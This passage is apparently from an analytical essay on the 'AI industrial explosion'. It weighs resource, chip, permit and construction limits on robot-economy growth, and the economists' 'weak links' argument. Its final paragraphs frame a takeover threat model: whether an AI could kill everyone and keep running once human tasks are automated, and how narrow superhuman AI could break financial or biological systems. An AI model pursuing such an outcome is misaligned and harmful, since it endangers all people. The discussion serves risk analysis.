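Binder notes, for example, that mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today. In an economy ten times as large, it would be about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could use aluminium instead for most electrical purposes. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would not slow growth much.

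Oil is a bigger problem, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Binder thinks switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

One reader of *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* thought advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to make. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but admitted that he had not examined them in detail. His tables cannot settle the question, because they record chip factories' purchases but omit their engineers' knowledge. If Lee is right about tacit knowledge in Taiwan, a fast-growing robot economy could run short of processors even if it had plenty of steel.

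Permits could add years. Denain and Rivière found that a new factory can take as little as six to nine months in China but usually takes two years or more in the West. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* assumes that AI removes all regulatory delay, but governments decide whether that happens. Binder argues elsewhere that strict rules would push robot factories into the next state or a rival country. This is a good reason to doubt that a ban would last everywhere, but rules could still cause delays. Owners also cannot easily move a mine or a river dam to a country with looser rules.

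### The fastest possible doubling

Construction time matters more as growth speeds up. In a simple model from *The AI industrial explosion, part 3*, each unit of capital produces k units of new capital a year, and the new capital takes L years to come into use. The growth rate g is then

g = k × e^(−gL).

With k = 1 and no delay, the economy doubles in about eight months. A six-month delay for constructing buildings raises that to twelve. If better technology raises k to 4, the doubling time falls to two months without the delay but only to about five with it, so better machines speed up growth much less when buildings take time to construct.

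In the final stage Forethought describes, very small machines reduce some of this delay, since small things are usually quicker to build. Forethought uses living things to estimate how fast such machines could multiply. Some bacteria double in hours but are probably too simple to rebuild an economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. Forethought therefore suggests that robots could double in days or weeks at the fastest.

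Engineers might do better than evolution, as a commenter on *The industrial explosion* objected and as Yudkowsky and Soares also argue. But the comparison with rats is too favorable to robots in one way. Rats multiply quickly when they have plenty of food, which other organisms have made. A robot economy would have to produce its own equivalent, including refined metals and computer chips.

Forethought also extended its experience curves to the point where robots used 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, enough for about 100 trillion of them. Depending on the curve, the doubling time fell to a few days, a few hours or less than a second. The last result is a good reason not to trust the curves so far beyond the data. The curves matter little for the first 100 million robots, because nearly all of this acceleration would come later.

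### Weak links

Some economists expect much slower growth because production requires many different tasks, and doing more of one does not make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the scarce tasks "weak links". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to this idea.

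Jones and Tonetti assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is well below 1, as Demirer and colleagues found for AI output and human effort in programming. If it is 0.5, total output Y follows a simple formula:

1 ÷ Y = (a ÷ M) + ((1 − a) ÷ H),

where a is the share of tasks that machines do, M is the machines' output on each of those tasks and H is people's output on each of the rest. Everything starts at 1. Suppose machines do 95% of tasks and become 100 times as productive, while people produce as much as before. Total output rises about 17-fold. If the machines became infinitely productive, it would rise 20-fold and stop.

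Binder also arrives at 20, by assuming that people whose jobs are automated move to the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then. His reply is weaker if those tasks need rare skills, since a laid-off accountant cannot quickly learn to run a lithography machine. Even so, production could grow a great deal before a few hard-to-automate tasks stopped it.

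Jones and Tonetti's model produces slow growth mainly because they expect automation to take a long time. In the model, new ideas lead to more automation, which leads to more ideas. They base the speed of this loop on American history. If AI continues the pattern since 1950, economic growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. They call the results preliminary. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they describe as "heroic".

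In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, which would double the economy in less than six years. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor thinks automation will come sooner, so he expects growth of at least 30%, which would double the economy in under three years.

*GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI, makes it easier for growth to take off. Investment buys computing power, computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Jones and Tonetti cite Epoch AI's work among studies that highlight the possibility of explosive growth. The model includes bottlenecks and the extra cost of expanding quickly, but its standard version assumes a planner who foresees the effects of AI and invests for everyone's benefit. It also does not distinguish manual tasks from mental ones, so more computing power automates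 plumbing in the same way as bookkeeping. Most of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee depends on that distinction, so the model cannot show how soon robots would replace manual workers.

The models differ less on what would happen after full automation. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly increase growth, even if people still did the research. As Binder puts it, anyone who forecasts slow growth is implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen.

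Whether AI could kill everyone and survive (question (a)) depends more on automating the last few tasks people do than on the growth rate. If an economy had grown 20-fold but people still did one task in 20, it would contain an enormous number of robots but would still stop if the people died.

Weak links offer no such protection against a catastrophe caused by AI, the subject of question (c). In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that they may delay the benefits of AI but bring its dangers forward, because breaking one link can be enough to break the chain. Someone with an AI that was superhuman only at software could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before machines could run either.
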